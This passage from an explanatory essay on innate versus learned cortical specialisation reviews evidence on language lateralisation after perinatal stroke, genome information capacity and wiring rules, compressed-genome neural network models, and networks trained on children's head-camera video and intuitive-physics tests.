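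Results from older children agree. Ozernov-Palchik, O'Brien and colleagues compared 273 children aged 4 to 16 with 107 adults in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* (2026). The left-sided bias was already as strong in the youngest children as in adults, although the areas' responses to language and their coordination with one another continued to increase with age. Some earlier studies had found that young children's responses were more balanced between the two sides. Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks in those studies were harder for children, and mental effort activates a different network, the multiple demand network, on both sides of the brain.

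The left-sided bias therefore seems to be present by the time researchers can test for a response to language itself. But children have heard a great deal of speech by 19 months, so these scans can't show that the bias came before learning.

### One location for many languages

The language network is in much the same place in speakers of very different languages. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* reanalyses scans of 86 people with 45 native languages from 12 language families. Sign languages, which people produce with their hands and understand by sight, activate the same network, so its location can't depend entirely on hearing or on control of the mouth.

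Experience still affects these areas. *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure* linked restricted childhood access to language to differences in the volume and thickness of two left-hemisphere language regions, one frontal and one temporal. Participants who started learning American Sign Language later judged its grammar less accurately (r = −0.65). Late learners may have missed more than language in childhood, but the result suggests that these areas need early language to develop normally.

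### When a stroke destroys the usual areas

If an inherited language system existed only in the left hemisphere, a baby who lost it should never acquire normal language. *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 15 people aged 9 to 26 who had had a stroke around birth. Each stroke had damaged at least a third of the cortex supplied by the left middle cerebral artery, which includes the usual language areas. While their brains were scanned, participants judged whether sentences such as "A big gray animal is an elephant" were true. Twelve healthy siblings took the same tests.

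| | 15 people with a stroke | 12 siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger response to sentences on the right | 14 | 0 |
| Correct answers in the scanner | 95.1% | 97.2% |
| Score on a simple test of sentence comprehension | 98% | 99.7% |

The groups differed significantly only on the simple comprehension test, where almost everyone scored nearly perfectly, and not on harder sentences, including passives and sentences with one clause inside another. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the right hemisphere can clearly support complex grammar.

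These participants had recovered unusually well, partly because Newport and colleagues excluded people with uncontrolled epilepsy and several other medical problems. Makin and Krakauer stress that recovery from such strokes is often poor. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* notes that children who had a stroke around birth often score below other children on language tests well into middle childhood, largely because of epilepsy. The study by Newport and colleagues is therefore better evidence of what the right hemisphere can do than of what usually happens after such a stroke.

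Sentences activated the participants' right frontal and temporal areas, which mirror the usual language areas on the left. Only the two people with the smallest strokes were exceptions. One used both hemispheres, but the right more, and the other mainly used the left. Some of the others had lost only the front or back part of the left-hemisphere language territory, but their language networks did not split into a frontal area in one hemisphere and a temporal area in the other.

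*Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* found that among four-year-olds who had had similar strokes, those whose brain connections favoured the right hemisphere more had better language skills. This counts against the view that children recover best when language stays in the left hemisphere.

The right-hemisphere areas also had to keep performing their usual functions, including recognising emotion in a person's voice. The participants with strokes did this just as well as their siblings did. When Newport and colleagues flipped the siblings' left-hemisphere responses to sentences onto the right, the flipped responses overlapped considerably with the responses to emotion. In the participants with strokes, the responses to sentences and emotion overlapped much less, so the two functions seem to have developed in largely separate patches.

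### An intact frontal lobe without language

*Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman known as EG, who grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke before or around birth. She found out at 25 from a brain scan. EG has an advanced degree and learned Russian as an adult. She scored 99% on a grammar test and in the 98th percentile on a test of verbal ability. Her right hemisphere contains a language network much like the one most people have on the left.

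EG's left frontal lobe was intact, so it could have developed a language area. But it did not respond to language in two rounds of testing three years apart. It did respond to arithmetic, so the tissue was working. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas can't develop without temporal ones. But EG is only one person, and the stroke might also have damaged connections that the frontal lobe needed.

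Each half of the cerebellum may depend less on the opposite side of the cortex, with which it mainly exchanges signals. EG's right cerebellum should have lacked signals from a language network, yet Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026), in *The cerebellum specializes for language*, found a patch there that responded to language but not to a demanding memory task. They also found responses to spoken stories in the right cerebellum of C1, a 14-year-old with normal language who was born without a left hemisphere. They did not subtract her response to meaningless speech, so some of the response may have been to sound. The researchers suggest that the cerebellum has some organisation of its own, although signals about language could also have reached it by another route.

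### Why language moves to the mirror image

Newport and colleagues conclude that after early brain damage, language can develop only in the frontal and temporal areas of the two hemispheres. Language in blind people's visual cortex would be an exception, but reports of it are disputed. In a child who has had a stroke, the visual cortex still processes images, and this competition may help keep language from developing there.

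Matching areas in the two hemispheres develop from the same genetic plan, so they have similar cells and connections. Language might therefore move to the mirror-image areas because only that kind of tissue can process it, or because only those areas receive the right signals. The tissue in EG's left frontal lobe was presumably suitable, since it would normally have become part of a language network, but it did not respond to language without a left temporal lobe. The same may be true of people who kept part of their left-hemisphere language territory but did not use it for language. This suggests that suitable tissue also needs the right connections to process language.

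A uniform learning algorithm would fit these findings if inherited connections determined which areas of the cortex received the signals needed to learn language. But the genome could also build a language circuit in each hemisphere, with the left one dominant unless it is damaged. The stroke results rule out an essential language system that exists only on the left, but not one that exists on both sides.

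Researchers also disagree about why the right hemisphere can take over only early in life. Newport and colleagues propose that young children use both hemispheres for language, so the right can continue if the left is damaged. Ozernov-Palchik and colleagues found a left-sided bias at four years, which counts against this, as do the results from toddlers. However, the strokes happened around birth, when both temporal lobes respond to speech. The proposal could therefore still be correct for the first months of life, but it would not explain recovery from damage at three or four.

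### Invented languages and impossible grammars

Constructed languages can help show what properties a language needs to engage the adult language network. In *Constructed languages are processed by the same brain mechanisms as natural languages*, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2025) scanned 19 Esperanto speakers, as well as speakers of fictional languages such as Klingon. Understanding these languages activated the same areas as understanding natural ones. Reading computer code relies instead on the multiple demand network, according to MIT News's account of the work.

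A language therefore doesn't need to have evolved over generations, or to have been learned in childhood, to engage the language network. Malik-Moraleda and colleagues think what matters is that people can use the language to express an open-ended range of meanings. But people who already spoke natural languages invented Esperanto and Klingon and gave them grammars that others could learn, so the results can't show how the network would respond to a grammar unlike that of any human language.

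Musso and colleagues tested this in 2003. They taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with invented rules based on counting words, like those of the impossible languages described above. As the volunteers improved on the real rules, activity increased in part of Broca's area, a region low in the left frontal lobe. It did not increase in the same way for the invented rules. Some linguists took this as evidence that Broca's area is specialised for the kinds of grammar that humans can naturally acquire.

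The experiment is weak evidence for an innate specialisation. Broca's area is defined by anatomy, and Fedorenko and colleagues point out that such regions contain several functional areas whose positions vary from person to person. Averaging scans across people can therefore mix signals from the language network with signals from its neighbours. The volunteers may also have treated counting words as a puzzle, which would engage the multiple demand network more than the language network. Even if the language network did respond more strongly to the real rules, it could have learned to do so from German, whose rules also depend on phrases.

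Later findings have similar problems. In *Merge-Generability as the Key Concept of Human Language*, artificial sentence patterns produced much less left frontal activity than natural ones. Left temporal activity also fell, so the effect was not specific to Broca's area. Berent, Pan and colleagues (2014) found in *Language Universals Engage Broca's Area* that the area's response changed steadily from syllables like "blif", which languages tend to favour, through "bnif" and "bdif" to "lbif". No English words begin with "bn", "bd" or "lb", so English speakers can't have learned to rank these combinations just from how often they hear them. But they may find some harder to pronounce than others.

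### Language, or something that language needs

The cortex could be predisposed towards an ability that language uses, such as processing nested structure, without being predisposed towards language itself. The adult language network does not respond to music, so it does not process nested structure in general. But it might have started with a broader role and become selective through use, as cortex does when people learn to read.

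One proposal is that the left hemisphere is better at tracking rapid changes in sound and the right at distinguishing frequencies. This could explain why words usually depend more on the left and tone of voice more on the right. Newport and colleagues note that nearly all the research on such biases has tested adults, whose hemispheres could differ because of their experience with language. A bias limited to sound also can't explain why sign languages use the same areas as spoken languages.

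A broader explanation is that language areas arise because of their connections. An area that receives information from both hearing and vision, and exchanges signals with regions that deal with meaning and other people, would be well placed to learn either a spoken or a signed language without inherited rules of grammar. Scans of deaf children who have not yet had access to a language could help test this idea. If their future language areas already responded strongly to gestures or other meaningful signals, those areas probably did not start out reserved for language. Weak responses would be harder to interpret, because an area reserved for language and a general learner without suitable input could both respond weakly.

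## How much wiring the genome can specify

An innate face template, sense of number or language circuit has to develop from information in the genome. The human genome would fit on a memory stick, so some researchers doubt that it has room for much knowledge. People often draw the wrong conclusion from the genome's small size.

### Counting the bits

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, so each letter can hold at most 2 bits. *The complete sequence of a human genome* gives a length of 3.055 billion letters, not counting the Y chromosome:

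3.055 billion × 2 bits ≈ 6.1 billion bits, or about 0.76 gigabytes

Everyone inherits two copies, but they are so similar that the second adds little.

The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* puts the number of synapses in the neocortex at about 150 trillion. The crudest way to record the wiring would be to write down which neuron each synapse leads to. Picking out one neuron among 16 billion takes log₂(16 billion) ≈ 34 bits:

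150 trillion × 34 bits ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁵ bits

Identifying the target neuron of every synapse, at 34 bits per synapse, would take about 830,000 times the genome's capacity. Estimates of the neuron count range from 7.2 to 32 billion, but this only changes the 34 bits to 33 or 35. Most connections are local, and choosing among the 100,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex would take 17 bits, which would halve the total. Even a single bit per synapse, marking it as strong or weak, would take about 25,000 times the genome's capacity.

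Much of the genome may also do nothing for development. *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome* reports that 53.9% of the complete sequence is repetitive. Biologists dispute how much of the genome is functional, and this percentage doesn't settle the question, because some repeats have a function and some unique DNA has none. One tenth serves here as a low, round estimate of the functional share.

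| Part of the genome counted | Capacity | How many times larger the list of synapses is |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6.1 billion bits (0.76 gigabytes) | 830,000 |
| The non-repetitive part | 2.8 billion bits (0.35 gigabytes) | 1.8 million |
| One tenth | 0.6 billion bits (76 megabytes) | 8.3 million |

The genome of a small enough animal could list every connection between its neurons. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A table with a yes or no for every pair of neurons would take about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. But the genome doesn't seem to contain such a list. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes* found that combinations of a few genes predict fairly well which neighbouring neurons connect. It also cites an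 observation that a worm neuron with slightly different neighbours forms different synapses, which would be odd if each synapse had its own genes.

### A map from two gradients

The human genome therefore can't list the cortex's synapses, or their strengths, one by one. But a short rule can specify an enormous number of connections, so the wiring at birth need not be random or useless.

The fibres from the retina to the superior colliculus form a map of the visual field. Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Complex computation from developmental priors* that graded amounts of receptors and the molecules they bind first set up this map. Competition between fibres helps, and spontaneous activity refines the map before the eyes open.

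In a simplified version, a retina of 1,000 by 1,000 cells sends one fibre from each cell to a target of the same size. The cells make two receptors, A and B. The amount of A rises from 0 in cells that see the far left of the scene to 1 in cells that see the far right, and the amount of B rises from 0 to 1 from bottom to top. The target has matching gradients of two marker molecules, a and b. Each fibre grows to the point where a = A and b = B, so a cell with A = 0.2 and B = 0.7 connects where a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, and its neighbour connects beside it.

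Listing the destinations of a million fibres would take 20 bits each, or 20 million bits. The four gradients need a starting and finishing level each, which takes 128 bits at 16 bits per number, plus the bits needed to state the matching rule. With 100 million cells, the list would grow to 2.7 billion bits, but the rule would stay the same.

One more rule makes the map useful before any learning. Suppose each target cell connects to the neurons that turn the head with a strength of a − 0.5, where positive values turn the head right and negative values turn it left. A flash at a = 0.2 produces −0.3, which turns the head left, and a flash at a = 0.9 produces +0.4, which turns it right by a larger amount. A newborn with this wiring would look towards anything that flashed.

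Such rules work only when the wiring has a pattern. A string of n bits can specify at most 2ⁿ wiring diagrams, so the genome can't specify the vast majority of conceivable cortices. Whether knowledge can be innate depends on how compactly a rule can express it. A crude face template might be a picture of 30 by 30 points with 8 bits of brightness at each, which is 7,200 bits, or about a millionth of the genome's capacity. Capacity limits therefore don't rule out an inherited face detector, although they do rule out inheriting an adult's memories of thousands of people.

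### Zador's case for compact innate circuits

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls the mismatch between genome and wiring the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rules rather than clever learning. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by the other species still digs its own species' type of burrow.

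Natural selection favours abilities that are present at birth. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If both reach the same adult level, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive to breed. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a higher adult level, as it does for things that differ from place to place. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

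Zador also suggests that the bottleneck improves what evolution passes on. He compares it to guessing the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, gives 10, while a curve with five can fit all four points and then give 42. Engineers call this mistake overfitting, and a constraint that discourages it a regulariser. A genome too small to record every detail of ancestral life would have to keep rules that work more widely. He offers as a possible example the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex, where one canonical circuit serves many tasks after minor changes.

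Zador therefore rejects the blank slate but gives a reason to expect a fairly uniform cortex, since reusing one design takes less information than specifying many. His examples of innate behaviour are weaker evidence about the cortex, because he does not show that walking or burrowing depends on cortical circuits. Byrnes would expect the inherited parts to lie outside the cortex.

Zador's evidence that a small genome is an advantage is also weak. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, so he infers that evolution could have given humans a bigger one. But a longer genome need not contain more information, since the extra length could be mostly repeated sequences.

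### Compressing a trained network

Zador and his colleagues later built a working model of the bottleneck. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used a small network as the "genome" of a large one:

1. Every unit in the large network gets a binary tag, which is 10 bits long in the simplest case.
2. The small network takes the tags of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair fills in all the weights of the large network.
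3. The large network trains briefly on a task, which changes its weights.
4. The small network trains to reproduce the changed weights, and its output becomes the large network's next starting point. The cycle then repeats, 500 times in the simplest case.

The team then tested the large network with the generated weights and no further training. A network with random weights would score 10% on either task.

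| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score "at birth" | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of thing | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network that played the video game BeamRider kept its excellent initial performance at up to about 3,500-fold compression. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of the digit network, its initial score fell to chance, so that score had depended on the particular pattern of connections.

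This is a small-scale example of evolutionary pretraining, and the possibility of such pretraining weakens Byrnes's argument from a uniform cortex to learning from scratch. The generated weights make the network useful from the start, although its architecture and learning rule are ordinary. The genome for the network that reads digits with 94% accuracy has 1,973 parameters. At 32 bits each, they would take up about 8 kilobytes, a hundred-thousandth of the capacity of human DNA. Genome size alone therefore doesn't rule out useful starting weights in the cortex.

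However, the head start did not make the networks learn faster. On photographs, they started with a higher score and then improved along the same curve as other networks. A network with weights inherited from digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. When the team moved from photographs to house numbers, generating only the first two layers from the compressed genome sped up learning more than copying the original weights did, while generating only the last two layers slowed it down. In this case at least, it was better to inherit the general features in the early layers and learn the specific ones in the later layers.

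Shuvaev and colleagues do not claim to model real development or evolution. Their genome learns directly from weights the large network acquired during its "life", which real genes cannot do. They argue that the result resembles ordinary evolution, because selection can gradually make a learned ability innate if acquiring it quickly helps an animal survive.

The compression ratios also depend on how many redundant weights the large networks had. Engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Encoding the cortex's wiring in the genome would require a compression ratio of hundreds of thousands, and the model already lost 13 percentage points of accuracy on photographs at 92-fold. The team points out that the smallest possible genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but nobody has shown that a cortex-sized network generated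 this way would do anything useful.

### Wiring from cell identity

Barabási and colleagues start from a more biological rule, in which the genes that two neurons express determine how strongly they connect:

W = X O Xᵀ

X records how much of each gene every neuron expresses, O records how strongly the products of each pair of genes attract each other, and W is the resulting table of connections. Suppose neuron 1 expresses only gene a, at a level of 2, neuron 2 expresses only gene b, at a level of 0.5, and the only attraction in O is from a to b, with strength 1. The connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 then has a strength of 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, and there is no connection the other way.

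Listing each neuron's genes separately saves little. A simple digit reader needed nine genes to match the 93% accuracy of ordinary training, and listing them for every neuron took about 90% as many parameters as listing the weights. A second version saves far more by setting gene activity according to a neuron's position. The neurons sit on a grid, and each gene's activity peaks at one point and fades with distance, much like the signalling gradients in the embryo. Each gene then needs only three numbers per layer, however many neurons there are. A larger digit reader built this way, with roughly 4,000-fold compression, scored above 80% before any direct training of its weights.

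Handwritten digits are easy to classify, though, and a purely mathematical compression scheme based on random numbers did about as well on the larger network, so the result may owe more to the task than to the biological rule. Barabási and colleagues also selected wiring rules by how well a network could classify new characters after one example of each. A version compressed tenfold reached 90.5%, against 89.5% for an ordinary network. An inherited rule can therefore help a network learn, at least slightly, if the rule is selected for that purpose.

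Other models don't specify individual connections. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass in which simulated evolution adjusted only the probability that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could control movement before learning anything. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a small genome were competent 8.4 times as often as randomly wired ones. That comparison is less reliable because only 65 random networks were competent and the two groups also had different distributions of weights.

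Connection probabilities let us estimate how much information a non-uniform cortex would need. A full table for the 24 cell subclasses that Jorstad and colleagues found has 24 × 24 = 576 probabilities. Giving each of the 180 areas mapped by Glasser and colleagues its own table would take about 104,000 numbers. At 8 bits each, that is about 100 kilobytes, or roughly one part in 7,000 of the genome's capacity. Development may need more information than this to produce the tables, but the bottleneck clearly does not force every area to share one circuit, and it leaves room for a good deal of variation. Reuse saves information, and Zador may be right that evolution favours it.

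### Does growth get round the limit?

In his book *The Self-Assembling Brain*, the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger argues that the brain's information has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the genome as a description of the finished brain. TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021) quotes his account of this process. At each step, some genes produce molecules that change which genes become active next, so growth reaches states that were impossible before.

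Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, also reject the blueprint metaphor, but they think "program" suggests too orderly a list of instructions. They compare the genome to the compressed code inside a generative model, a network that can, for example, produce new pictures of horses after training on many existing ones. In their comparison, evolution is the training, and the embryo's development turns the code into an animal. The genome only has to steer processes such as protein folding and cell adhesion, which otherwise follow from the laws of physics.

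These describe development better than a blueprint does, but they don't remove the limit. A simple computer model called a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells, shows why. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so 8 bits can specify the whole rule. Some rules produce intricate patterns that, as far as anyone knows, can only be found by running the rule step by step, which is Hiesinger's point. But there are only 2⁸ = 256 rules, so from the same starting row they can produce at most 256 patterns, however long they run.

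The same reasoning applies to brains. If two embryos had identical genomes, surroundings and chance events, they would grow identical brains. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity* puts it in terms of a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that a finished object can't be more complex than the program and data that produce it. Any further information in the brain has to come from outside the genome:

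- The egg supplies proteins and packaged DNA. Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's genome directed the making of both, so they are unlikely to add much.
- Physics supplies a lot of structure, but the same structure for every species, so it can't by itself explain why one animal inherits a fear of hawks and another doesn't.
- Chance supplies a great deal of information, as in the wiring of fruit flies' Kenyon cells. None of it is about the world.
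- The environment supplies information that is about the world. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) uses the term "developmental compression" for cases where an outside cue replaces one that the genome would otherwise have to encode.

Some biologists say that development creates information, which is true if information means improbability. *How Does Genetic Information Enable Life?* argues that an embryo gains information as its cells interact, because a body is a far less probable arrangement than a random heap of cells. But development doesn't increase the number of different bodies that the genome can specify. Mitchell and Cheney themselves accept this limit, and call the genome an information bottleneck that can't specify the number, position and type of every cell.

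Their account does change how the arithmetic applies to specialised areas. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genes affect many traits, so no stretch of DNA affects only the face area. Breeders still routinely change one trait without shifting the averages of other traits, by selecting combinations of variants whose side effects cancel out. Evolution could in principle tune a single cortical area in the same way.

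### The short distance from chimpanzee to human

A related argument is based on how similar humans are to chimpanzees. The two lineages separated a few million years ago, and their DNA differs by only about 1% where it can be lined up letter by letter. There was too little time, and there were seemingly too few genetic changes, for evolution to produce separate circuits for mathematics, writing and chess. The simplest explanation would be that humans have more of a general-purpose cortex that apes already had. Zador makes a similar point about mammals in general. The basic organisation of the neocortex is about 100 million years old, and he sees no evidence that human brains use fundamentally new principles.

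Neuron counts give this some support. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a gorilla's or orangutan's. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex holds only 7.6% of human cortical neurons, close to the 8% in comparable frontal areas of the mouse. They think the total number of cortical neurons is the most likely explanation for human abilities.

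But 1% of the genome is about 30 million letters, or 60 million bits, which is nearly a thousand times the size of the compressed digit reader. If half of the changes occurred in the human lineage and 99% of those had no effect, 150,000 changes with an effect would remain. A few changes can also matter a great deal. *A human-specific microRNA controls the timing of excitatory synaptogenesis* describes experiments in which the human version of the gene *FOXP2* made connections between the cortex and striatum of mice more plastic, and another human gene delayed the maturation of their cortical synapses. A small genetic difference is therefore as compatible with a modified learning process as with a larger cortex.

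Slower development is the main rival explanation. *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* states that synapses take roughly 5 to 10 years to form in humans, months in macaques and weeks in mice, which may give people a longer period of intense learning. In Byrnes's terms, this would be a changed hyperparameter, so it too would be consistent with a shared algorithm.

The importance of neuron number is disputed. Some stereological counts give the pilot whale more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human figure. The team that studied the minke whale had predicted only about 3 billion for the pilot whale, using the isotropic fractionator. If the higher count is right, either neuron number alone doesn't explain human abilities or whales are far more capable than they seem.

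The comparison is most persuasive for recent skills such as algebra, which evolution can't have prepared anyone for. It has no bearing on structure that existed before the lineages split. If their common ancestor had a face template or a sense of number, humans could have kept it without any new genes.

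## Artificial networks that start without knowledge

The genome has room to encode a face detector, but the cortex may be able to learn to detect faces without inheriting one. Simulations can test whether a learner without innate knowledge could acquire such an ability from the kind of input an animal receives. Researchers give an artificial network random initial weights, train it on images or video, and test whether it has acquired the ability. Success shows that the ability can be learned from that input, although it may still be innate in animals. Failure is weaker evidence, because another network might have succeeded. Researchers use language models in the same way in the debate over whether grammar is innate.

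### Face detectors made by chance

Some networks contain face-selective units before any training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet, a standard image-recognition network, random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. On average, about 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. These units were about as selective as face neurons recorded in macaques.

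Untrained networks can also contain units that prefer objects other than faces. One network had 465 units that preferred faces and 772 that preferred horns. When Baek and colleagues tested photographs from 1,000 categories, they found selective units for 39 of them. These units were more common for categories whose pictures produced similar responses in the network (r = 0.59), so face-selective units may be common because faces share a simple, distinctive layout.

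The preference weakened when the team then trained the network on photographs without recognisable faces, and strengthened when they added faces as a category. The weakening fits the suggestion that the face-deprived monkeys had an early bias and lost it. But the preference also weakened after training on ordinary photographs that included unlabelled faces, so in this set-up exposure to faces was not enough to maintain it.

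Face-selective units in untrained networks are poor candidates for innate knowledge. Baek and colleagues could use them to detect faces only after training a separate classifier on labelled examples. Different random weights make different units selective, so the next layer has to learn which ones to use, as in Byrnes's argument about pattern separation. A face-selective neuron in a newborn is therefore compatible with learning from scratch. Chance selectivity can't explain why an inexperienced chick walks towards a face, though, because the chick's response to faces must already be connected to its movements in the right way.

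Number may be similar. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes work that found number-selective units in untrained networks.

### Separate systems and face patches

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained one network both to identify faces and to classify objects. According to Miao (2025), who reused the network, its training covered 1,714 people and 423 object categories. Researchers can disable some of the network's filters and measure how much performance on each task drops, which shows whether the tasks depend on the same filters.

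The network had largely separated the two tasks. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports that its early stages were general and its final ones were dedicated to faces, as in the brain. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said they "didn't build anything face-ish" into it. However, they did train it to tell 1,714 people apart and gave it the right answers during training. The result suggests that a learner given this task will develop a face system, but it does not explain what would give the cortex that task.

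A standard network has no equivalent of a face patch, because its units have no positions on a cortical sheet. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, placed the units of each layer on a simulated sheet, arranged as a map of the visual field because newborns already have one. They trained the network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, without using the labels. Training reduced the sum of two losses:

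total loss = task loss + 0.25 × spatial loss

One artificial network learned by reducing two losses, a task loss and a spatial loss. The task loss is low when two altered copies of a photograph produce similar outputs and different photographs produce different ones. The spatial loss is low when neighbouring units respond more similarly than distant ones. An early layer of the network developed a map of edge orientations, with pinwheels like those in the primary visual cortex (V1).

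| | Both losses | Task loss only | Untrained | Macaque V1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharply tuned units | 20–31% | 35–50% | 1–3% | 45% |
| Smoothness of orientation map | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.68 |
| Pinwheel density (scaled to the map's spacing) | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | 0 | About 3.1 |

A later layer formed patches selective for faces, places and other categories, similar in number and size to those in human visual cortex. One training procedure produced both an edge map and face patches, and Mountcastle's proposal would require the same of the cortex. However, some of the match is built in, because Margalit and colleagues chose the value 0.25 by comparing the network with brain data.

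Other methods produce similar patches. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut obtained them by penalising long connections and restricting which units could excite or inhibit others (*A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*). Doshi and Konkle obtained face and scene regions by fitting a smooth map to a network's responses (*Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, 2023). We therefore can't infer from face patches which of these procedures, if any, the brain follows.

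Models will also have to explain why visual cortex organizes objects by more than category. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues, 2025) found that part of human visual cortex arranges bodies, hands and tools partly by how they relate to action.

### Learning from a child's head camera

The photographs in ImageNet are clear and varied, unlike most of what a baby sees. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) used a more realistic source, SAYCam, which is video from head cameras worn by three young children. Each child wore the camera for an hour or two a week, from six to eight months old until two or two and a half years old. The researchers trained networks on each child's video without labels, then tested how useful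 the learned features were for nine tasks, such as recognising objects and places.

| Training material | Average score (full ImageNet = 100) |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 18.6 |
| One child, 137 to 194 hours | 64.5 to 69.7 |
| All three children, 472 hours | 70.2 |
| Adults' head cameras, 200 hours | 65.6 |
| Short YouTube clips, 200 hours | 74.5 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 69.7 |

The networks also grouped pictures of dogs, birds, vehicles and food without learning any names for them. Most were transformers that started with no information about which parts of a picture were next to each other, but they did about as well as a convolutional network. So the built-in architectural advantage that Byrnes's commenter emphasised made little difference here.

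The networks were worse at separating objects from their backgrounds. When Orhan and Lake gave a related network the top half of a picture, it could continue the colours and rough outline but not draw convincing legs on a dog. They conclude that a child may not need strong innate biases to learn broad categories, but leave open whether human-level understanding of objects requires such biases.

The comparison with children is unfair in both directions. The three children's recordings total about 40 days of waking life, and a child of two and a half has had more than twenty times as much. But the networks had help from labelled examples, which the researchers used in the tests to connect the networks' features to categories. The recordings also begin too late to explain the category information that O'Doherty and colleagues found in two-month-olds.

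### Objects that disappear

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted the infant looking-time method to a network called V-JEPA. During training, the network receives a video with parts hidden and predicts its own internal description of those parts, a list of numbers, instead of the colour of every pixel.

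To test the network, researchers show it two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They measure the prediction error, which they call surprise, by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual numbers. If the network predicts (3, 5) and the possible video produces (3, 4), the error is 0 + 1 = 1. If the impossible video produces (1, 0), the error is 2 + 5 = 7. The network is correct if the impossible video produces the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

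V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third, while untrained networks scored near chance. A version trained only on tutorial videos, such as cooking lessons, detected 86% of violations of object permanence in the first set, compared with 51% for untrained networks. But it was no better than untrained networks at detecting objects that passed through each other or collided wrongly. Baillargeon's experiment showed infants a screen that turned through a box, which is a case of one object passing through another, so V-JEPA does not reproduce everything that infants seem to know.

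Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding physics doesn't require built-in core knowledge. Their most striking evidence is a network that scored above 70% after training on only 128 hours of unique video, about a ninth of the time a three-month-old has been awake. But the network went through that video about 2,000 times, the equivalent of watching for 30 years. It also processed clips of only three or four seconds, so it wasn't tracking objects hidden for long.

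Harder tests make the conclusion less certain. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on SAYCam and tested it on IntPhys 2, a newer set of videos with realistic shadows and sometimes a moving camera.

| Network | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
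| VideoMAE, a different design | The same head-camera recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of tutorials (from Garrido and colleagues) | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | More than 1.73 million hours of varied video | 52% |
| People | – | 96% |

The 128-hour network had done well on simpler videos, so what it learned did not transfer to more realistic ones. The network trained on nearly 3,700 times as much video as SAYCam contains did no better, which suggests that more of the same data would not fix the problem. But because every network scored so close to chance, we can't tell from this test whether video from a child's view trains networks better or worse than other video. Su and colleagues also found that the error often rose and fell almost identically in the possible and impossible videos, so small amounts of noise could change the answer.

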